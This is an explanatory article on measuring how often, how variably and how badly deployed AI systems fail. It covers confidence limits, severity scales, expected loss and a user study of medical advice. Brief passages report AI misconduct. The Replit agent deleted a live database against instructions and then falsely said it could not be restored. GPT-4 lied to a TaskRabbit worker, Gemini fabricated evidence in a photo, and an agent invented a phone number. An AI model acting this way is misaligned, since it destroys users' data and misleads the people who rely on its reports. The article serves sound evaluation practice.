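# Evaluating Deployed AI Systems: Measuring How Often, How Variably and How Badly They Fail

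## What a single demonstration can show

Evaluating an AI system means testing it against stated criteria to find out how well it does a job. For a system that is deployed or about to be, the main things to learn are how often it fails, how much its results vary between runs, and how much harm its failures do. Organisations need to know this before they release a system and for as long as they run it, especially when it acts without a person checking its work. Often they have only a demonstration, in which somebody gives the system a task and the system completes it.

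Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a day and wants an AI assistant to handle them. (The retailer and all figures about it are invented.) For each request, the assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, then approves the refund, refuses it or passes the request to an employee. In a demonstration by the company selling the assistant, a customer asks for $40 back on a kettle that arrived broken 12 days ago, and the assistant approves the refund within seconds. The retailer's managers have to decide how much they can conclude from this demonstration.

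### Basic terms

The examples in this table all come from the invented refund assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI that turns an input into an output, without the product built around it | The language model that the seller rents from an AI company |
| System | The model together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters, interface and human procedures, as deployed | That model plus the refund policy, the order database, the payment software and the employees who take over difficult requests |
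| Test case | One defined input or task with a stated criterion for success | The kettle request, where success means a $40 refund to the customer's card |
| Trial | One attempt by the system at one test case | The assistant handles the kettle request once |
| Grader | The program, model or person that judges whether a trial succeeded | A script that looks for the $40 in the payment records |
| Failure rate | The share of cases in a stated population on which the system fails | 200 wrong decisions among one day's 10,000 requests, or 2% |
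| Severity | How much harm a failure does, rated on a scale fixed before testing | A refund one dollar short is minor; a refund to a stranger's account is serious |
| Confidence interval | A range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95% | An auditor checks 400 requests at random and finds 8 errors, which gives a range of about 1% to 4% |

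Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams from the maker of the Claude models, defines trials and graders in much the same way. It also separates the record of a trial from its outcome. A flight-booking assistant may end a conversation with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Managers who watch the kettle demonstration are acting as graders, and they cannot tell from the chat window alone whether any money moved.

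### Why the same request can give different results

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

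NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government AI bodies, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because the company running the model processes requests in batches. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two outputs then diverge.

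The effect is larger for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and call software tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 software problems. Two runs at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Randomness also enters from outside the model. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation, alongside sampling and hardware. In the invented refund assistant example, the order database might respond late on one run and promptly on the next.

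*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks in real business software, shows how much scores can vary between runs of the same task. The researchers reset the software to an identical starting state before each run, but one model's score on one task still ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs. On an expense reimbursement task, Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.80 on the first run and 0.10 on the third, while Google's Gemini scored 0.10 on the first two and 0.70 on the third. A buyer who saw only one run would have chosen Qwen if it was the first and Gemini if it was the third.

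Real customers also phrase their requests differently from a presenter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning, just as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing. Many of the 15 models they tested did worse on the reworded versions, although most did well when the researchers deliberately made a software tool fail. The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

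### How people choose what to demonstrate

A demonstration is one run on one input, and somebody usually picked both. This need not be dishonest, since a presenter naturally chooses a task that the system handles well, rehearses it, and fixes whatever breaks. But picking has a large effect on what an audience sees. If a hypothetical system fails on 80% of its trials, and its maker records ten independent attempts and shows the best one, the chance of having a success to show is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

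*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a field of research that went wrong in this way. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The story became famous, but nobody had worked out how often a chimpanzee that signs all day would produce an apt pair by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and counted what Nim signed. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

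Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote this history as a warning to researchers who study whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. In one much-repeated story they discuss, OpenAI's GPT-4 model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing on the model's behalf, so any success was partly the researcher's. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish striking examples also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. The same advice applies to sales demonstrations.

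### The arithmetic of a few successes

Suppose instead that the retailer draws one real customer request at random, runs the assistant on it once, and the assistant gets it right. Even this fair test rules out very little.

Call the unknown failure rate p. The chance of a success on one random trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high failure rates. To find out which rates it excludes at 95% confidence, look for the rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

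(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above that value, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures. The limit is one-sided because the only concern here is that the failure rate might be high.

| Successes, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

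A system that fails 95 times in 100 still passes a single random trial one time in 20, so one success cannot exclude it. Ten successes in a row still cannot exclude a failure rate of about 26%, which would mean roughly 2,600 wrong decisions a day in the invented example. That figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and the true rate could be a tenth of one percent.

The formula is an old one in medicine, where researchers often try a treatment on a handful of patients and see no side effects. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive it for that situation and caution against concluding from a small sample without side effects that a treatment is harmless. In one of their examples, the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take a protective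 treatment alongside the drug and none of them loses any hearing, doctors can conclude only, with 90% confidence, that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

Both conditions in the derivation matter. The trials have to be independent, and they have to come from the population that the failure rate describes. Ten runs of the kettle request say something about the kettle request. They put no limit on how often the invented assistant mishandles gift cards, split payments or messages in Spanish. A demonstration that somebody chose fails the second condition too, so even the weak limit of 95% does not strictly apply to it. (Larger samples, and failures too rare for a small sample to catch, need more careful interval methods.)

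### What one success or one failure does establish

One genuine success proves that success is possible, which is sometimes what people need to know. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues set an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. After two dry runs to sort out the set-up, the agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. A person had to step in once, when the agent could not find login details it already had, and the agent also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A single attempt gives almost no information about how often agents would succeed. The team still told Apple about it four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps. The failure rate hardly matters for such a warning, since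 a spammer can keep submitting.

The same paper gives an example of how success on a hard task may imply little about easy ones. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that, as supplied, it failed on "hello world", the few-line program beginners start with. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) studies this gap systematically by testing models repeatedly on tasks that people find elementary. It checks whether they succeed every time, while many tests only measure whether they can succeed at all.

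A single failure is limited in the same way. *'I don't understand how this happens'* (Collins, December 2026) reported on a user who gave Gemini a photo of a broken dryer and asked it to mark the fault with an arrow. Gemini edited a broken wire into the picture. The incident proves that the system can fabricate evidence of a fault, but not how often it does so, because the failures that reach the news come from an enormous and uncounted number of uses. If the hypothetical refund assistant made an outrageous error once in a million requests, it would make one about every 100 days, while a rate of once in a hundred requests would mean 100 errors a day. A news story about one of those errors would look much the same in either case.

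Even so, a single failure can justify stopping a release, whatever the failure rate, for two reasons. First, it disproves any claim that the failure cannot happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, which showed that the instructions were not a sufficient safeguard. Second, some failures would do intolerable harm even if they happened only once. A low rate may not prevent that, since at 10,000 requests a day a one-in-10,000 failure happens about once a day. The people responsible still have to check that the failure was real and could occur in actual use, because a contrived test can produce almost any result.

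### Rate, variation and severity

To show more than that a failure is possible, an evaluator has to measure the failure rate, variation and severity separately, because knowing one is not enough to infer the others.

Two versions of the invented refund assistant could both have a failure rate of 2% and make about 200 mistakes a day. Version A fails every time on the 2% of requests that involve gift cards and never on anything else. Version B has a 2% chance of failing on any request. The retailer can make version A safe by sending all gift-card requests to employees, but no such rule would help with version B. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton University researchers sent to the US standards agency NIST, makes the same point about models with identical accuracy, explaining that a targeted remedy is possible only if the failures occur on a fixed, identifiable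 set of tasks rather than changing from run to run. A single demonstration would not distinguish the two versions, because a randomly chosen request would go well 98% of the time with both.

A lower failure rate does not guarantee steadier behaviour either. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, even though larger models are generally more capable. They used only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 customer-service problems, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. But their results are enough to show that larger models should not be assumed to be more consistent.

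A system can fail less often and yet do more damage. If the invented assistant underpays 200 customers a day by one dollar each, its failure rate is 2% and the damage is $200 a day. If it makes only two mistakes a day but each one pays $5,000 to a fraudster, the failure rate falls to 0.02% and the damage rises to $10,000. In customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation for every model, while severe violations were rare. The team still kept safety out of its overall reliability score, because averaging would give a good score to an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

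## Defining failure and rating its severity

An evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure before counting any, because the same records can give very different failure rates under different definitions. The usual order is to state the decision the evaluation will inform, choose the unit to count, read real transcripts, group the failures in them, write a severity scale and check that two people apply it the same way. Evaluators should finish all these steps before anyone scores the test.

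### The decision and the unit

Which failures matter depends on the decision. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, illustrates this with fabricated information. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might process the wrong refund.

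In the invented refund example, suppose the managers are deciding whether the assistant may pay refunds of up to $100 without an employee's approval. A payment to the wrong person would then be a serious failure, while a clumsy but correct message would hardly matter. If the assistant only drafted replies for employees to send, employees would spend time on clumsy messages all day, but they could still stop a wrong payment.

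Failures can be counted per answer, per conversation or per completed task. If each answer from the invented assistant has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and a conversation contains five answers, then about 9.6% of conversations (1 − 0.98^5) contain at least one wrong answer. The share of refunds that go wrong may be lower, since the assistant can correct itself before it pays. For a decision about payments, it makes sense to count failures per completed refund.

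The choice of unit also makes a large difference in published results. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 AI-written notes of medical consultations, sentence by sentence. They found hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the consultation, in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. But the notes averaged about 29 sentences each, so up to 42% of them could have contained a hallucination. A doctor who signs whole notes needs the rate per note. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and differences in unit alone could produce a gap that large.

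### Finding and grouping the failures

People who define failures from memory tend to list the ones they already expect, so starting from transcripts is better. In the invented example, two employees could read 100 randomly chosen conversations alongside the payment records and write a sentence about each thing that went wrong. They would sort the sentences into groups only afterwards, such as wrong amount, wrong recipient, valid claim refused, and payment promised but never made. Singapore AISI also recommends reading logs, particularly for agents, because some failures appear only over a sequence of steps.

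An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but a fraudster who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. It is safest to record the outcome and any broken rule separately, so that a good outcome does not hide the violation.

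Omissions are easy to leave out of a definition of failure, but they can cause most of the harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The study also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. It could never give bad advice, but it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model in the study. Similarly, a refund assistant that passed every request to an employee would never pay the wrong person, so its managers have to decide whether a needless transfer is a failure.

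### Writing a severity scale

Each level of a severity scale needs a definition and an example, because people read words like "serious" differently. The invented retailer might use this one:

| Level | Harm if nobody catches the failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Somebody loses less than $5, or is briefly annoyed | The refund is one dollar short |
| Moderate | Somebody loses $5 to $100 | The assistant refuses a valid $40 claim for a broken kettle |
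| Serious | Somebody loses more than $100, or money or personal data reaches a stranger | The refund goes to another customer's account |
| Critical | Many customers suffer at once, or the retailer cannot undo the damage | The assistant deletes the order records |

The phrase "if nobody catches the failure" means that raters judge the harm a failure could have caused, rather than the harm it did cause. Asgari and colleagues did the same, calling an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. This approach suits testing before release, when no customer or patient has been harmed yet. Raters still need to consider only plausible consequences, because they could imagine a way for almost any error to end in disaster.

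Under that definition, 84 of the 191 hallucinations in the clinical notes were major, or 44%. The doctors also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences as relevant information missing from the notes, and 286 of these omissions were major, or 16.7%. Hallucinations were more likely to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions, so a team that fixed only hallucinations would leave most of the major errors in place.

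These figures are averages over 18 experiments with 25 notes each. One approach, which extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations, while one of the best set-ups produced two and no major omissions. All the notes whose model the study names came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was testing prompts for its own product. The rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the study's method is still useful, and it is uncommon. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

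### Checking that raters agree

Two people should rate the same failures without seeing each other's ratings. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of failures that they put at the same level, but this can look high by chance when most failures are minor. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two employees of the invented retailer rate the same 100 failures and agree on 80. Each rates 70 as minor, 20 as moderate, 8 as serious and 2 as critical. If they assigned ratings at random in those proportions, they would agree about 54% of the time (0.70² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.02²). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. A weighted version of kappa penalizes confusing minor with moderate less than confusing minor with critical.

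A single agreement figure can still hide disagreement about the worst failures. In the NOHARM study, three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible medical actions on a nine-point scale, and the team reported 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions. But the team counted ratings as concordant if they fell within three neighbouring points. On that scale, leaving out an action rated 7 is a mild harm, 8 is moderate and 9 is severe. Three physicians who chose 7, 8 and 9 would therefore count as concordant, although each chose a different level of severity.

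Raters also need a rule for settling disagreements. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review each note and a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience decide where they differed. Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowered it by one level. This rule stops one unusually cautious rater from inflating the count, but it also downgrades harms that two of the three physicians considered severe. Even under this rule, the potential for severe harm was present in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system. The grading software pushed these figures up because it often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics.

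If agreement is poor, the raters should discuss the failures they rated differently, rewrite the definitions and try again on new examples. The definitions should then stay fixed until scoring is finished. Otherwise, a team that hopes to release a system may find reasons to downgrade serious failures to moderate. If a new kind of failure turns up during scoring, the team can add it to the list and rescore every version under the new rules.

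### Expected loss

When the costs of failures are known, the evaluator can combine rate and severity into an expected loss, which is the average cost per case, including the cases that go well:

expected loss = sum over all types of failure of (failure rate × cost per failure)

Suppose a retailer is choosing between its current assistant and a new version. The current version fails on 3% of requests, and each failure costs $1. The new version fails on 1%, but one in 50 of its failures costs $1,000 and the rest cost $1.

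- Current version: 0.03 × $1 = $0.03 per request
- New version: 0.01 × (0.98 × $1 + 0.02 × $1,000) = about $0.21 per request

The new version makes a third as many mistakes as the current one, but at 10,000 requests a day its expected loss is about $2,100 a day, compared with $300 for the current version. About 95% of the new version's expected loss comes from a failure that happens once in 5,000 requests. A test on 400 random requests would miss that failure about 92% of the time, and the new version would then look like a clear improvement.

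If the retailer doesn't know exactly what the expensive failure costs, it can work out the cost at which the two versions would be equally good, which here is $101. If the managers are confident that the true cost is higher, they should keep the current version, whether that cost is $500 or $5,000.

Expected loss is most useful for frequent, recoverable losses that a business can add up over a year. It treats 1,000 losses of $1 as equal to one loss of $1,000, which is reasonable for a large retailer. But it would also treat a large enough number of delayed appointments as equal to a death, which many people would reject no matter how large the number.

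### Compliance and harm severity

Many failures have no obvious price. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score the safety of AI agents with two measures based on a list of rules, such as charging the correct amount and verifying the customer's identity. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity looks only at the tasks with violations and takes the worst violation in each, with a weight w of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high:

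S_comp = tasks without a violation / all tasks

S_harm = 1 − average w over the tasks with a violation

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, so a high S_harm means that the violations were mild. Leaving clean tasks out of S_harm prevents a large number of them from making the violations look milder. The two scores combine into a safety score that has the same structure as an expected loss:

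R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

Two hypothetical agents each complete 100 tasks. Agent X commits a low-severity violation on 14 of them, so its safety score is 1 − 0.14 × 0.25, or 0.965. Agent Y commits violations on 10 tasks, with eight rated low, one medium and one high. Their average weight is 0.35, so Agent Y's safety score is 1 − 0.10 × 0.35, which is also 0.965. An agent with a high-severity violation can therefore get the same combined score as one with only low-severity violations.

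This masking would get worse if an evaluator then averaged safety with other qualities, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint that good scores on the other qualities cannot offset.

GPT-4o, a language model, rated the severity of each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions described scores of 6 to 8 as "high" and gave exposure of personal information as an example, but the formula counts those scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as a judge has its own reliability problems.

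### The objection to multiplying ratings

Severity levels form an ordinal scale, so they rank a serious failure as worse than a moderate one without specifying whether it is twice as bad or 50 times as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) argues that multiplying such ratings is meaningless because the numbers are only placeholders for words. The error is easy to miss when "high" and "moderate" are written as 3 and 2.

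The choice of weights can determine which system ranks higher. The table below adds up the two hypothetical agents' violations under three sets of weights. The second set is proportional to the weights of Rabanser and colleagues, and the third comes from the NOHARM study.

| Weights for low, medium and high | Agent X: 14 low | Agent Y: 8 low, 1 medium, 1 high | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 14 | 13 | Y |
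| 1, 2, 4 (Rabanser and colleagues) | 14 | 14 | Tie |
| 1, 8, 24 (Wu and colleagues) | 14 | 40 | X |

Wu and colleagues chose their weights by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. That is a sensible precaution against arbitrary rankings, but not evidence that a severe medical error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Combining ratings in a grid instead of multiplying them does not solve the problem. Krisper compares two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would probably count as frequent, but the second would get a high risk rating and the first only a medium one, because each spill is larger in the second. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

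Krisper concludes that evaluators should estimate real quantities, with ranges to show their uncertainty. This is the best option when the harm is money or spilled fuel, which is why the expected loss in dollars was legitimate. A leaked medical record is much harder to quantify. Without a defensible number, the evaluator can choose not to combine the levels.

### Counts, limits and unacceptable failures

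The simplest alternative is to report the number of cases tested and the number of failures at each severity level, so that readers can apply their own weights. Average severity alone is not enough. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but an average can be low even when a few errors are dangerous.

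The organisation can then set a separate limit for each level. The invented retailer might accept minor failures on 2% of requests and serious ones on 0.01%. Reducing one-dollar errors could not then make up for extra payments to strangers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on assurance for banks' AI agents, proposes a similar rule. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement would not receive a reliability profile, however well it performed on average.

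Singapore AISI also advises evaluators to name the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and to fix and retest the system whenever one appears, even if it performs well overall. For other failures, it suggests comparing the system with its previous version, similar systems or people doing the same job. Passing a retest cannot prove that an unacceptable failure will never happen, so the organisation also needs to ask whether the system should be able to cause it.

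The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the Replit agent in July 2025 when it deleted a live database. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. According to Lemkin's account, reported by Fortune (2025), the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually. The false statement was a second failure, and a user who believed it might have given up on data that could still be saved.

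Suppose an agent completes 999 tasks perfectly and deletes a database on the thousandth. Its success rate is 99.9%, and the combined safety score of Rabanser and colleagues is 0.999. Their separate harm score, S_harm, does reveal the problem, since it is 0 when the only violation has the maximum weight. But if the agent had also committed low-severity violations on nine other tasks, S_harm would rise to about 0.68, even though the agent had behaved worse. Reporting one critical failure in 1,000 tasks would be clearer than any of these scores.

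Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically; an agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, however often it fails. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

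## Testing the model alone and testing the whole system

Replit's main repair changed which databases its agent could reach. Testing the language model alone would have given the same score before and after that repair. Evaluators have to decide how much of the system to test, and that decision limits what they can learn from the results.

The examples in this table come from the invented refund assistant.

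| What the evaluator tests | Question the test can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model, on stored questions | Does the model have the knowledge and skill for the job? | Given the refund policy and a tidy summary of an order, does the model choose the right decision? |
| One component | Does this part do its own job when it gets the right input? | Does the search tool find the policy clause on broken goods? |
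| The full system, in a copy of its real setting | Do the parts together produce the right final result? | Does $40 reach the right card in a copy of the payment software? |
| The system with real users | Do people get what they need from it? | Do customers with valid claims end up with their money? |

Offline evaluation uses stored or simulated cases, so it does not affect real users. End-to-end evaluation judges the final result of the whole system, including its users where they matter. Narrow tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so they are useful for choosing between models. Tests with real users are slow and expensive, and a failure can hurt somebody, so they usually come last and often start with a small share of users.

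*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by the questions they can answer. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but not whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work, because the test doesn't include people using the assistant. Singapore AISI similarly notes that a model ranked high on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company connects it to its own data, filters and procedures.

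### Locating a fault

Suppose the refund assistant handles 400 test requests in a copy of the retailer's software and gets 32 of them wrong. This end-to-end result shows that the assistant has a problem, but not which part causes it. The assistant has a retrieval tool that searches the refund policy for the relevant clause, a model that decides whether to grant the refund, a tool call that orders the payment, and a filter that blocks suspicious payments. An error in any of these parts could deny a refund to a customer with a valid claim.

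The engineers start with retrieval, comparing the clause that the tool returned for each of the 32 failed requests with the clause that applies. In 27 cases the tool returned an old version of the policy, which allowed 14 days for a claim instead of 30. They then paste in the current clause and run the 32 requests again, and 26 come out right. Some might have come out right on a second run anyway, so the engineers also rerun all 32 without the correction, and only two succeed. The retrieval tool therefore caused most of the failures, and a better model would have fixed very few of them.

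The same method works for other faults. Singapore AISI gives the example of a system that leaks private data. If the leak happens when the system calls a tool, the developers need to fix the safeguards on that tool. If it happens in the final answer, they may need a better output filter.

After a repair, the team still has to repeat the end-to-end test on all 400 requests, because the repair may have caused a regression, a failure on something that worked before. Components can also pass their own tests but fail when combined. In the invented example, the order database might write 3 April as 03/04, which the model reads as 4 March, so it refuses a valid claim as too late. Both components would pass separate tests if the model's test spelled out the date, since the database returned the correct date and the model would then have decided correctly.

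### How errors compound over many steps

It is tempting to skip the end-to-end test and calculate its result from the success rates of the steps. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failed step ruins the task, then

chance that the task succeeds = p^n

An agent that succeeds at each of 20 independent steps 95% of the time will complete all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To complete all 20 steps 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each one about 99.7% of the time. An agent that looks dependable at every step can therefore fail on most long tasks.

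The calculation no longer holds when the system can recover from its errors. Suppose the system detects a share d of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same 95% chance of success. The success rate per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × d × 0.95. The first three rows of the table apply this formula.

| Hypothetical task of 20 steps, each 95% likely to succeed at first | Tasks that succeed |
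|---|---|
| The system notices no failures | 36% |
| It notices half of its failures and retries once | 59% |
| It notices every failure and retries once | 95% |
| It never retries, but all the failures fall on the same 5% of tasks | 95% |

Recovery only helps if the system can notice the error, undo it and do better on the next attempt. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and rewrite the faulty line, but a refund assistant that has paid the wrong person may not be able to get the money back. If a model misreads a policy clause once, it may well misread it the same way again, and a retry would then help much less than the formula would lead us to expect.

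The last row of the table involves no recovery. Its steps are not independent, because some tasks are hard throughout and the others are easy throughout. Dependence can also lower the task success rate. If every failure fell on a different task, 20 steps that each fail 5% of the time would ruin every task. With 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, anywhere from 0% to 95% of tasks can therefore succeed, even without retries. The 36% figure is a good reason to worry about long tasks, but it cannot replace measuring the outcomes of finished tasks.

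### Medical advice with and without people

Users are also part of many systems, and their role is harder to test. The most detailed evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised study that compared language models working alone with members of the public using the same models.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked each to work through up to two scenarios as if they had the symptoms. They assigned participants at random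 to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer's conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers collected 600 answers in each group and also gave the scenarios and questions directly to each model 600 times.

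| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model. The models alone chose the right course of action in an average of 56.3% of cases. Participants using a model did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

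The comparison with the control group shows that these participants would have been at least as well off without the models, whereas a hospital that relied on the model-only test would have expected a very useful assistant.

### Where the information was lost

The middle column of the table helps to locate the fault, as a component test would. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. The success rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

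Part of the loss before that point came from what participants typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

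Small differences in how participants described their symptoms could lead to dangerous advice. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in the scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the one sent to emergency care had said the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about this, because it is an important clue.

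The models also made mistakes. Some gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones, and one recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Participants could sometimes correct these mistakes. In a conversation about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it back to a correct conclusion.

The larger loss came after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. Part of this loss may come from the scoring, since a longer list has more chances of containing a match. But the scoring cannot explain why the control group did better, because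 the researchers scored its answers the same way.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often measure medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and tested the same three models on them. The models typically scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. Yet in several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the matching exam questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it gave a correct answer. An exam question contains the facts that matter and usually offers a few options, but a person with a headache has to work out which facts matter and then decide whether to believe the answer.

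Simulated users are a more realistic substitute because they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use plain language and no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

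A simulation could still be useful if it got overall accuracy wrong but identified the difficult scenarios. To check, the researchers fitted a line for each model that predicted real participants' accuracy on a scenario from simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not help predict which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, a weak relationship. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

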